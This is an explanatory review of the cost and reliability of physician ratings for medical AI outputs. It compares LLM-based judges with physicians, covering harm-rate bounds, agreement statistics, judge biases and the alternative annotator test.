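More ratings per output are worthwhile when a team needs a dependable score for each one, such as when testing how closely a model's scores match human scores. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models. When the measure was the average gap between model and human scores, even a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. At ten minutes a rating, that would take physicians more than 4,000 hours. When the measure was how often each model won, it was better to have more items and fewer ratings per item.

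Even 25 raters may be too few if each has consistent habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Neither dataset was medical, and people may disagree more about offensive language than physicians do about a drug interaction, so the exact numbers may not apply to medicine.

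### Rare harms

Small samples can miss even fairly large differences between systems. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two chatbots on 15 questions that patients ask after a positive test for high-risk HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. Each chatbot answered every question three times, and five gynaecologists each rated all 90 answers, for a total of 450 ratings.

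A majority of raters found no major error or potential for harm in 42 of ChatGPT's 45 answers and 38 of DeepSeek's 45. The difference is 8.9 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from −13.3 to 31.1, so either chatbot could be safer. A study would need about 190 independent answers from each chatbot, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Five raters spending ten minutes on each answer would need more than 300 hours in total.

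Counting only major errors, ChatGPT had none in 45 answers. To see how much reassurance that gives, suppose that the true rate of major errors is $p$. The chance that $n$ independent answers are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

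Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. For 45 answers, the rule gives a limit of 6.7%. Hao and colleagues report a slightly higher limit of 7.9% because their interval allows for error in both directions.

| Reviews with no harm found | Harm rate could still be | Hours at 10 minutes | Cost at $133.30 an hour |
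|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 17 | $2,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 | $6,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 | $66,700 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 | $666,500 |

These figures assume only one rater per output. If the median decision-support study, with 22 outputs, found no harmful ones, the result would still be compatible with a harm rate as high as about 13%. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many reviews, all without finding harm. If one of the 3,000 outputs is harmful, the team needs about 4,740 reviews in total, with no further harms, to restore the 0.1% limit.

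The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every harm. If physicians catch only half of the harmful outputs, 3,000 clean reviews support a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%. This matters most for omissions. Shorter reviews save less time than they seem to, because a rushed physician who misses more harms has to review more outputs to support the same limit.

Repeated answers to the same question cause a similar problem. Hao and colleagues had 45 answers from ChatGPT but only 15 questions. If a model tends to repeat its mistakes when asked the same question again, those 45 answers give less information than answers to 45 different questions would. In the extreme case, they give only as much as 15 answers, and the limit rises to about 18%. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* adjusted for this in a test on abnormal cervical screening results. GPT-5.3 made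 no unsafe major errors when it received guideline-based instructions, but the interval still included error rates up to 6%.

Reviewers can find more harms per hour by checking outputs where they expect problems. In a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a model used red alerts to flag content in clinicians' notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with these alerts and rated 11 unsafe and inappropriate. That is about one in 91, so at ten minutes per review, finding one takes about 15 hours. If the rate were 0.1%, it would take about 167 hours. But the 1.1% rate applies only to outputs with red alerts, not to the whole system, and the sample leaves out cases where the model should have raised a red alert and didn't.

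### Reviewing a system in daily use

A test before launch can be limited to a few hundred cases, but a popular system produces more outputs than that every minute. Feng and colleagues report that physicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day. Reviewing 1% of the answers, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,670 hours a day. That would require 208 physicians working eight hours every day of the week and cost about $81 million a year in wages. At the 127 seconds physicians took per comparison in Real-POCQi, the review would still take about 350 hours a day, or 44 physicians.

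Use of a model can also grow much faster than the supply of reviewers. The number of clinicians using OpenEvidence each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The United States employs about 755,000 physicians.

However, the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many answers physicians review and very little on how many the system gives, so a company doesn't need to review a fixed share of its traffic. If physicians find no failures in a random sample of 3,000 answers, that supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, whether the system answers ten thousand questions a day or a million. Reviewing 3,000 answers a month would cost about $67,000, which a large company could afford.

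The sample can't protect individual patients. At a million questions a day, a harm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 harmful answers daily, and a review of 1% of the traffic would include about ten of them. An overall rate can also hide a specialty where the system does badly. To support the 0.1% limit separately for each of the 36 specialties in OpenEvidence's initial sample, reviewers would have to check 108,000 answers and find no harm in any of them. That would take 18,000 hours and cost about $2.4 million.

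Checking every answer is too expensive even where wages are low. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who provide basic care in villages. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that if each of them asked a model one question every working day, reviewing the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even if reviewers were paid a tenth of what the study paid its raters. They consider expert evaluation the gold standard for research but unsustainable for overseeing a system in use.

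The study also paid general practitioners about $5.43 to write an answer, less than the $9.17 it paid senior doctors to rate one. At those rates, having a general practitioner answer every question would be cheaper than having a senior doctor check every answer from a model. Routine checking would not require scoring on 11 criteria, as the senior doctors did, and a quick look for dangerous advice would cost less, but the model saves little money if checking an answer costs about as much as writing one.

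### Longer outputs and newer models

The time per review also depends on the length of the models' answers. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, estimate that one model can produce 400 to 500 pages of structured answers to 40 cases about blood vessel disease. Four models would produce 1,600 to 2,000 pages, which one rater would need 53 to 67 hours to read at two minutes a page. Reading alone would take 20 to 25 minutes per answer, at least twice the hospital's allowance for a review.

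The cases also span surgery on the arteries of the limbs, heart procedures and treatment inside the brain's blood vessels. Few physicians are expert in all three, so a team that wants six qualified raters for every answer might need as many as 18 people.

The ratings apply only to the models that produced the outputs. Repeating the hospital's full comparison four times a year would take 3,200 physician hours and cost about $427,000. If only one of the four models has changed, physicians could rate its 200 new outputs in 200 hours. They should probably also rerate some old outputs mixed in with the new ones, without knowing which are which, because their standards may have shifted since the last round.

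The hospital may not know when a model has changed. Hao and colleagues collected chatbot answers over two weeks and could not verify that the models stayed the same throughout. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. For this reason, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* that evaluation has to continue after a system passes its initial tests.

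Publication adds to the delay. Dinc and Ardic tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2026, when both were already old, and published in October. They had also planned to test Llama 3.1, but it was unavailable, so they used Llama 3.3. Feng and colleagues collected their physicians' ratings within six days in June 2026, but by September OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.5, one of the four systems they tested, with GPT-6 Astra as its leading model. Feng and colleagues name the cost of collecting new expert ratings as a barrier to keeping their benchmark current.

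## Automated judges compared with physicians

Automated judges are far cheaper than physicians. In 2025, Croxford and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rate summaries of patient records with PDSQI-9, the nine-attribute form that physicians use. Each rating took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while physicians needed about ten minutes. At that price, the hospital in the earlier example could have an automated judge rate all 800 outputs seven times for $280, instead of paying six physicians $106,640.

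Researchers disagree about whether such ratings can replace those of physicians. Croxford and colleagues found strong agreement between the judge and a panel of seven. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six judges on German hospital texts and concluded that the judges could not safely replace experts. The two teams used different tasks, prompts and models. They also measured success differently, which explains more of the disagreement than one might expect.

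### How a judge works

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks the answers of AIVA, a chatbot that answers Mayo Clinic patients' questions before and after surgery. The judge and AIVA both use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each exchange, the judge receives the patient's question, AIVA's answer, the type of surgery and the passages of approved health information that AIVA retrieved. It can also draw on a separate collection of approved guidance.

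The prompt divides the task into steps:

1. Decide whether AIVA is meant to answer the question. Wound care is within its scope, for example, and insurance is not.
2. For a question within scope, decide whether the answer is accurate, complete and safe.
3. For any other question, decide whether AIVA properly declined or redirected the patient.
4. Choose one of four labels, and give the reasons, the evidence, any safety concern and a level of confidence.

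The prompt also contains rules for borderline cases and examples of correct labels. To develop the prompt, two physicians asked AIVA 132 invented questions, and the team revised it where the judge's labels differed from the physicians'. The team then left the prompt unchanged for the test on real patients.

Many automated judges get much less help. For the Real-POCQi comparison of OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models, Feng and colleagues told each judge to act as an expert US physician, then gave it a question, two answers and the same five criteria the physicians used. They included no guidelines, reference answer or examples in the prompt, and asked for ratings without reasons.

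Developers can also train or adjust a judge using physicians' ratings. In Croxford and colleagues' tests, training raised the ICC of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.33 to 0.56, though o3-mini did much better with only five examples in its prompt. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' ratings of second opinions on 110 difficult published cases to calibrate a judge, which then scored 3,040 reports on 190 other cases.

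A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote for labels and by averaging for scores. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) used a jury to check 6,400 chatbot answers to questions about eyes. Two models judged each answer, and a third decided when the first two disagreed.

Juries work best when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

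$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90% of cases. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

Letting judges discuss their scores can make them less independent. Croxford and colleagues tried this with several copies of o3-mini, and the ICC with physicians fell from 0.818 for a single judge to 0.768. In one case, the single judge gave a summary 3 out of 5 for organisation because one event was out of place, which matched the physicians' median score. In the discussion, both judges praised the summary's chronological order and the group settled on a 5.

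### Agreement across published studies

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used automated judges on medical tasks. Seven appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. The largest group, 54 studies, dealt with decision support such as diagnosis and triage. Two-thirds of all the studies used an OpenAI model as a judge, most often GPT-4o, and 18 combined several verdicts.

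Li and colleagues summarised agreement between judges and experts for the studies that reported one of three common measures:

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that agree | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

These are good results, but they cover at most 36 of the 134 studies. Researchers whose judge agreed poorly with experts may also have been less likely to publish the agreement figure. The kappa range leaves out a low value that Li and colleagues mention in the text. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 after researchers had altered them.

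Judges tended to agree with experts more on narrow tasks. Agreement was 0.89 when a judge checked single facts in hospital summaries against the record, and 0.73 when one rated the quality of mental health counselling. The definition of agreement can matter as much as the task. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

### Studies in which judges come close to physicians

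Some of the best evidence for automated judges comes from studies that compared them with several physicians on the same outputs. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested nine judges on 19,000 short answers to questions from medical students' flashcards, with ratings from ten physicians. The table shows results for the best of the nine, Gemini 3 Flash, alongside results from three other teams.

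| Study | Task | Judge with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | Score summaries on nine attributes | ICC 0.82 | ICC 0.87 |
| Collaco and colleagues | Label answers to surgical patients | Kappa 0.85 | |
| Bulla and colleagues | Accuracy of answers about eyes | Kappa 0.75 and 0.79 | Kappa 0.66 |
| Bulla and colleagues | Completeness of the same answers | Kappa 0.44 and 0.47 | Kappa 0.57 |
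| Philipp and colleagues | Correctness of flashcard answers | Kappa 0.69 | Kappa 0.71 |

Croxford and colleagues compared the median score of seven physicians with the median of seven runs of the judge, on 40 summaries. Medians remove much of the noise on both sides, so the same judge would agree less with any single physician. One physician's reliability on this form is about 0.48, by the earlier estimate, and the panel's is 0.867. The usual correction for noise then gives

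$$0.82 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.48}{0.867}} \approx 0.61$$

as a rough figure for agreement with one physician. The drop comes from the physician's inconsistency and says nothing against the judge.

Noise also affects the result from MedHELM, a collection of medical tests. Pakull and colleagues report that its jury reached an agreement of 0.47 with clinicians, slightly higher than the 0.43 between clinicians. A judge can agree with clinicians more closely than they agree with each other. If a single clinician's reliability is 0.43 and errors are independent, a judge that always gave the true score would correlate with that clinician at √0.43, or about 0.66. The jury's 0.47 is therefore comparable to a second clinician's agreement and well below what a perfect judge would reach.

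Most disagreements between o3-mini's scores and the physicians' also went in the same direction, a small bias that the ICC of 0.82 does not show. The median difference was zero, but the middle half of the differences ranged from 0 to 1 point.

In the Mayo Clinic study, the judge and physicians chose the same label for 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. The judge flagged 322 of the 357 answers that the physicians considered incorrect, along with 50 that they considered correct. The 35 missed errors and 50 false flags largely cancelled out, so the judge put the accuracy of the chatbot, AIVA, at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%. The judge could therefore track AIVA's overall performance well, although it would miss about one wrong answer in ten.

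The judge may catch subtle errors less often than that catch rate suggests, because "incorrect" included cases where AIVA had no information to give, and a missing answer is easier to spot than a wrong dose. In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge flagged the answer as incomplete or too vague, so some of them reflect a stricter standard than the physicians'.

In the eye study, the jury agreed with two doctors about accuracy more closely than the doctors agreed with each other. The jury had a reference answer for every question, written by one of the two doctors, a senior ophthalmologist. That probably raised his agreement with the jury, but the jury also reached a kappa of 0.75 with the other doctor, a resident. By the jury's count, about as many of the 640 sampled answers were inaccurate as accurate. Kappa would probably be lower in ordinary use, where most answers are accurate.

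The jury did worse on completeness, although it only had to check whether the answer addressed every medical question in the patient's message. Judging whether the answer left out anything else the patient needed to know would probably be harder.

Philipp and colleagues' judges had an even easier task, because each answer only had to fill a gap in a sentence. The result is still useful because the questions were in German and the judges ran at their lowest available reasoning settings. The physicians could decline to rate an answer outside their expertise, and did so more often as questions became harder, but seven of the nine automated judges declined in at most 0.51% of cases.

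### What pooled agreement can hide

Pakull and colleagues published their audit in November 2026. They used texts from University Hospital Essen that specialists had already rated in three ways:

- scoring summaries of medical reports and nursing records, mostly from 1 to 5
- choosing between two discharge summaries, one human-written and one by a model
- checking for errors in letters that explained treatment recommendations to cancer patients

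The six judges were open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. For each task, the team picked a judge that matched the experts comparatively well and worked out what would have changed if it had replaced them. The chosen judges would have put 57.2% of scores in a different category, changed 41.7% of the winners in head-to-head comparisons, and missed 10.2% of the errors that specialists considered major or critical.

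The judges looked much better on the scoring task by the usual statistics. Pakull and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works better than kappa when most outputs get similar scores. The judges' AC2 values, pooled over all criteria, ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 on the report summaries and from 0.69 to 0.86 on the nursing summaries. Values from 0.61 are commonly called "substantial" and those from 0.81 "almost perfect".

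An extreme example shows how these figures can coexist with so many changed scores. Suppose that physicians give every summary a 4 and the judge gives every summary a 5. With quadratic weights, a gap of one point costs only 1/16, so weighted agreement is 15/16, or 0.938. Gwet's formula puts chance agreement for these scores at 0.469, which gives

$$\text{AC2} = \frac{0.938 - 0.469}{1 - 0.469} \approx 0.88$$

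The judge scores every summary one point too high, so it disagrees with the physicians about all of them. One statistic still rates their agreement "almost perfect", while weighted kappa for the same scores is 0. Neither result reveals the constant one-point error, which is what a hospital needs to know about.

Averaging over criteria can hide errors in opposite directions. The table shows how many points GPT-OSS-120B's scores differed from the experts' on the five-point scale.

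| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | +1.31 | |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organised | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Cited | | +0.49 |
| Abstractive | | −0.99 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

The judge scored accuracy too high and thoroughness too low, but a single overall score would hide this because the seven nursing figures average −0.05. Overrating accuracy is the more dangerous error if a hospital uses the scores to approve a system. The low thoroughness scores are harder to interpret because experts often miss omissions, and the judge may have detected some that they did not.

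The audit does not provide a human comparison for the 57.2% figure. Individual experts also differ from their panel, and the audit's benchmark for human performance was an average error of 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries, so a single physician would also have changed many scores. All the automated judges were significantly worse than this benchmark on the report summaries, but most were statistically indistinguishable from it on the nursing summaries.

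Pakull and colleagues also report that judges diverged most from experts when the experts were unanimous. That finding depends on a measure that compares the whole spread of scores and penalises any deviation more heavily when the experts all agree. By average error, the judges did slightly better on the unanimous cases than on the others.

The error check is the closest of the three tasks to a safety test. Judges found between 13% and 90% of the serious errors, depending on the model and prompt. The 10.2% miss rate is for the best combination, which Pakull and colleagues chose using the same letters, so the rate may be higher on new ones. Its 95% confidence interval is 5% to 18%. This combination also raised many false alarms and had the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists.

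### Order, authorship and style

A judge that compares two texts should pick the same one whichever comes first. Pakull and colleagues showed automated judges each of 35 pairs of discharge summaries in both orders, and the judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, agreed with the majority of experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement hardly changed, at 50% and 48%.

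Developers can limit this position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict stays the same. Randomising the order, as Feng and colleagues did, keeps the bias from favouring one system on average but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. Only 8 of the 134 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed used such corrections.

The audit also reports that judges favour text written by a model, but its test does not clearly separate this identity bias from a preference for whichever text comes first. When MedGemma changed its choice after a swap, for instance, it nearly always moved from the human-written summary to the model-written one. A judge that preferred the first text would do the same, because it would pick the human-written summary when that came first and the model-written one after the swap.

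The overall choices are somewhat better evidence. GPT-OSS-120B preferred the model's summary in 33.7% of comparisons, while the clinicians preferred it in 7.4% and called 8.0% ties. Part of the gap may reflect the judge's poor ability to tell which summary was better, since choosing at random would favor the model's summary half the time. The clinicians may also have been biased. They also judged which summary was human-written and agreed almost perfectly, so they could apparently tell the texts apart, and their views on AI may have influenced their other answers.

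Self-preference, in which a model favours its own answers, has appeared in some studies but not others. Feng and colleagues found a strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, especially for accuracy and clinical utility. In Philipp and colleagues' study, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. But Croxford and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated its own summaries less favourably than Mixtral, another judge, did.

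Even a judge without self-preference can make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. If Gemini 2.5 Flash has learned incorrectly that a drug is safe before surgery, it may give that advice as AIVA and then approve it as the judge. The approved guidance in the prompt should catch some of these errors, but only on topics it covers. Collaco and colleagues could measure the problem by having another company's model judge the same 1,285 exchanges and checking whether it caught more of the 35 wrong answers.

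Style can mislead judges too. Li and colleagues describe studies in which judges rewarded fluent but inaccurate text, or mistook good organisation for completeness. In one study of clinical summaries, some judges' scores tracked expert ratings less closely than BERTScore did.

### When judges rank systems

A team choosing between systems may not care about individual scores as long as the judge ranks the systems correctly. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that the physicians had compared. The judges usually agreed about the winner, OpenEvidence, but not about the rest. Averaged over the criteria, Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the physicians' was:

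| Judge | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |
| Jury | −0.067 |

Tau is the number of pairs of systems ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems form only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau by 0.33. On accuracy, the physicians' results for Gemini and Claude differed by only 0.6 percentage points, so a judge's tau could fall by 0.33 for reversing an order that was probably due to chance.

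GPT-5.5's negative average tau is harder to excuse, because it means the model placed another system above OpenEvidence on at least one criterion. Even a judge that put OpenEvidence first and reversed the order of the other three would get three pairs right and three wrong, for a tau of 0. The jury's average was also negative, so it too must have placed another system first at least once, and combining the three judges did not remove the problem.

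The judges also gave more extreme verdicts than the physicians, which Feng and colleagues describe as overconfidence. The judges were prompted to use the full scale and to call a tie only when two answers were indistinguishable, which may have made their verdicts more extreme. The physicians called many ties, which suggests that they applied a looser standard for ties.

It is also unclear how closely a second group of physicians would have matched the first group's ranking. Individual physicians agreed only modestly in this study, and their combined ranking has some error. Splitting the 149 physicians at random into two groups and comparing the groups' rankings would provide a baseline. If tau between the two rankings were about 0.5, Gemini's result would look quite good.

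Automated judges can disagree with each other just as much. Dinc and Ardic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o score the four models' answers to their 40 blood vessel cases, using the same rubric of six criteria worth up to 2 points each. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two judges' scores was only 0.153.

| Model that wrote the answers | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Score from GPT-4o |
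|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

Each judge ranked the other's model first and its own second, the opposite of self-preference. The judges disagreed most about Gemini, which had received all 40 cases in one session and confused one case with another 15 times. Claude still gave partial credit when the reasoning was medically sound, while GPT-4o gave almost none. If the 15 errors affected 15 different cases, full marks on the other 25 would give Gemini only 300 points, so Claude must have given the mixed-up answers an average of at least 8.7 points out of 12.

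Dinc and Ardic deliberately included no physician scores, so their study cannot show which judge was closer to expert opinion overall. But GPT-4o's approach to answers about the wrong patient seems clearly better, because such a treatment plan is useless however well it is argued. Scoring these answers zero would probably remove much of the disagreement. The ICC is also low partly because both judges gave GPT-4o and Claude high marks on most cases.

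### Why the results conflict

The kind of task explains part of the difference. Automated judges did best when they could check an answer against something specific, such as approved guidance, a reference answer or the patient's notes. They did worse when they had to decide which of two plausible texts was better. Physicians also disagreed about such choices in Real-POCQi. Disagreement among clinicians cannot explain the audit's results on discharge summaries, however, because the clinicians there had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 with one another, while the judges' agreement with them was between 0.20 and 0.50.

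Results also vary by criterion, so a single figure for a judge can mislead. Collaco and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that illustrate this. Williams and colleagues compared judges with clinicians on answers to community health workers, and their best judge matched human evaluators on only four of eleven criteria. Shi and colleagues compared automated evaluators with more than 400 physicians on real clinical cases and found that the evaluators leaned in the same direction as the physicians but missed some clinical context. A hospital could reasonably use a judge for the criteria where it has done well and keep physicians for the others.

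Prompts affect how well automated judges perform, but a more detailed prompt is not always better. When Pakull and colleagues added the human raters' written rules to the prompt, the average scoring error increased for every model, by up to a quarter of a point. Adding examples of expert ratings reduced the error for three models and improved head-to-head accuracy for all six. The written rules did help four of the six models find more errors in the patient letters. No prompt improved any model's performance on all three tasks. Croxford and colleagues' best judge used examples, and the Mayo Clinic judge used both rules and examples, so these teams may have found prompts that suited their tasks.

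Language is a less likely explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash came close to physicians on Philipp and colleagues' German questions. Pakull and colleagues do note, however, that judges become less consistent outside English.

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. On ordinary agreement statistics, the audit mostly reproduced the earlier finding that judges can score summaries about as consistently as experts do. Its most critical results came from counting the individual decisions that would change if a judge replaced the physicians. An ICC of 0.82 for o3-mini does not measure those changes, so the audit contradicts Croxford and colleagues' result less directly than it first appears to.

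Stronger models may also do better. The audit's judges had between 24 and 235 billion parameters. Pakull and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. Feng and colleagues used leading models of mid-2026, but with reasoning set to "minimal". A judge that answers almost at once, without looking anything up, has little chance to work out whether a claim is true.

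Reasoning does not reliably make a model a better judge, however. In Croxford and colleagues' study, the reasoning model o3-mini agreed with physicians more closely than GPT-4o did on almost every attribute. For example, physicians and o3-mini both gave one summary 2 out of 5 for how well it connected the facts, while GPT-4o gave it a 5 and cited its "excellent synthesis". In the German audit, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen model scored report summaries less accurately than the ordinary version. With the rule-based prompt, it found 62% of the serious errors in the patient letters, compared with 90% for the ordinary version, though it raised fewer false alarms.

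Researchers could use the public Real-POCQi data to repeat that comparison with newer judges, full reasoning and access to medical literature. Running the same model at several reasoning settings would show how much of its disagreement with physicians comes from using the minimal one.

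## Tests for replacing human raters, and ways to combine them with judges

Researchers often defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with a physician about as often as a second physician would. A judge can meet this standard without catching any dangerous answers. Suppose two physicians check 100 answers and each flags five as dangerous, including three that both flag. They agree on 96 answers. A judge that calls every answer safe agrees with each physician on 95.

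Cohen's kappa would reveal the problem with this judge, because it would be 0. But a judge can have a good kappa because it shares physicians' habits, such as a preference for long answers, and averaging over several criteria can hide errors in opposite directions.

Matching a second physician is also a low standard for a judge, because single physicians' ratings are noisy. In Philipp and colleagues' study of German flashcard answers, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61. Comparing each physician with the consensus of the others gave 0.71, since a consensus is more stable than one person's verdict. The best judge's kappa with the consensus was 0.69, slightly below the physicians' 0.71. Comparing it with the 0.61 would make the judge look better than a physician, but that figure measures agreement with one person rather than with a consensus.

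Even with high agreement, a judge's overall score for a model can be far off. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with experts on a share $r$ of outputs can misstate a model's pass rate by up to $1-r$ in either direction. At 85% agreement, the judge could rate one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, so it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 30 points, and leading models usually differ by much less.

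In the worst case, a judge ranks models in reverse order of accuracy. Suppose it marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model answers correctly all the questions the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal test with a yes-or-no result, the alt-test for short. ("Annotator" is another word for rater.) It needs at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 outputs that all of them have rated are usually enough. The steps are:

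1. Leave one human out.
2. For each output, see whether the judge or that human is closer to the remaining humans. With labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", closeness is the share of the remaining humans who gave the same label.
3. Work out the share of outputs on which the judge was at least as close, $\rho^{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which the human was at least as close, $\rho^{\text{human}}$. Ties count for both.
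4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is high enough after allowing a margin $\varepsilon$ for its lower cost:

$$\rho^{\text{judge}} > \rho^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

5. Repeat this for each human, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the humans.

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.

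Suppose three physicians label 100 answers as safe or unsafe and all agree on 81. Physician A is the lone dissenter on 2 of the other 19, B on 7 and C on 10. The judge's labels match the majority on all 19 but differ from the unanimous label on 16 of the 81.

| Physician left out | Judge closer | Physician closer | Tied | Gap | p-value at ε = 0.2 | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 16 | 82 | 0.14 | 0.07 | No |
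| B | 7 | 16 | 77 | 0.09 | 0.011 | Yes |
| C | 10 | 16 | 74 | 0.06 | 0.004 | Yes |

For physician A, the gap $\rho^{\text{human}} - \rho^{\text{judge}}$ is 0.98 − 0.84 = 0.14, which is below the margin of 0.2, but not by enough to rule out chance. The judge's wins against B and C remain significant after correction for three tests, so it beats two of the three physicians and passes.

The judge agrees with the physicians less often (78% on average) than they agree with each other (87%), and it passes only because of the margin. With a margin of 0.1, it would lose to all three. Calderon and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in their own data, where nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

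The rule of thumb gives experts the widest margin because they are expensive and usually reliable, but mistakes in medicine can do serious harm. Calderon and colleagues accept that the margin should take the harm from mistakes into account, and that a high-stakes field may require a judge to beat more than half of the humans. A hospital would struggle to justify using the default of 0.2 for a safety check, because the judge in this example contradicted a unanimous panel on 16 of 100 answers.

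### Rare labels and separate criteria

A judge that calls every answer safe can also pass the basic alt-test. If three physicians agree that the same five of 100 answers are unsafe and the rest are safe, the judge disagrees with them on only those five. Its agreement with the panel is then 0.05 lower than each physician's, and it passes when the allowed margin is 0.2 or even 0.1.

Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' experiments. On one set of news summaries, human raters gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly top scores. Across all four criteria, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the humans'. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the outputs so that rare labels count for more. A hospital should also check how many of the dangerous outputs the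 judge caught.

They also recommend testing each criterion separately. On images of skin lesions, every model they tried passed the tests for colour features, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, which are also warning signs of melanoma. Bokov and colleagues argue that a medical judge needs validating against physicians on every criterion. The number of tests then grows quickly: nine criteria and three physicians make 27 comparisons, and the correction for multiple comparisons has to cover all of them.

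When a field has only one suitable expert, a team can recruit less qualified raters and test whether their ratings or the judge's are closer to the expert's. This could work for a rare disease with one specialist and several residents, but the judge will pass easily if the residents are poor raters.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (November 2026) applies the alt-test to the grading of students' written answers in medicine and economics. It reports that at least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria, although only 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed overall. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some may have passed by chance. A team that chooses a judge this way should test it again on new answers.

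### When the raters change from one output to the next

The alt-test requires each human to rate many of the same outputs, which is often impractical. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study in which 288 raters each rated only ten pairs of texts. With so little data per person, the number of humans the judge beat was uninformative. Large physician studies also tend to collect few ratings per person. In the OpenEvidence study, each physician made about eight comparisons on average.

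*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version that does not depend on who gave which rating. It draws a random sample of outputs, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings for each. It measures agreement among the ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one human rating per output with the judge's and measures agreement again. The test repeats this several hundred times, and the judge passes if agreement stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

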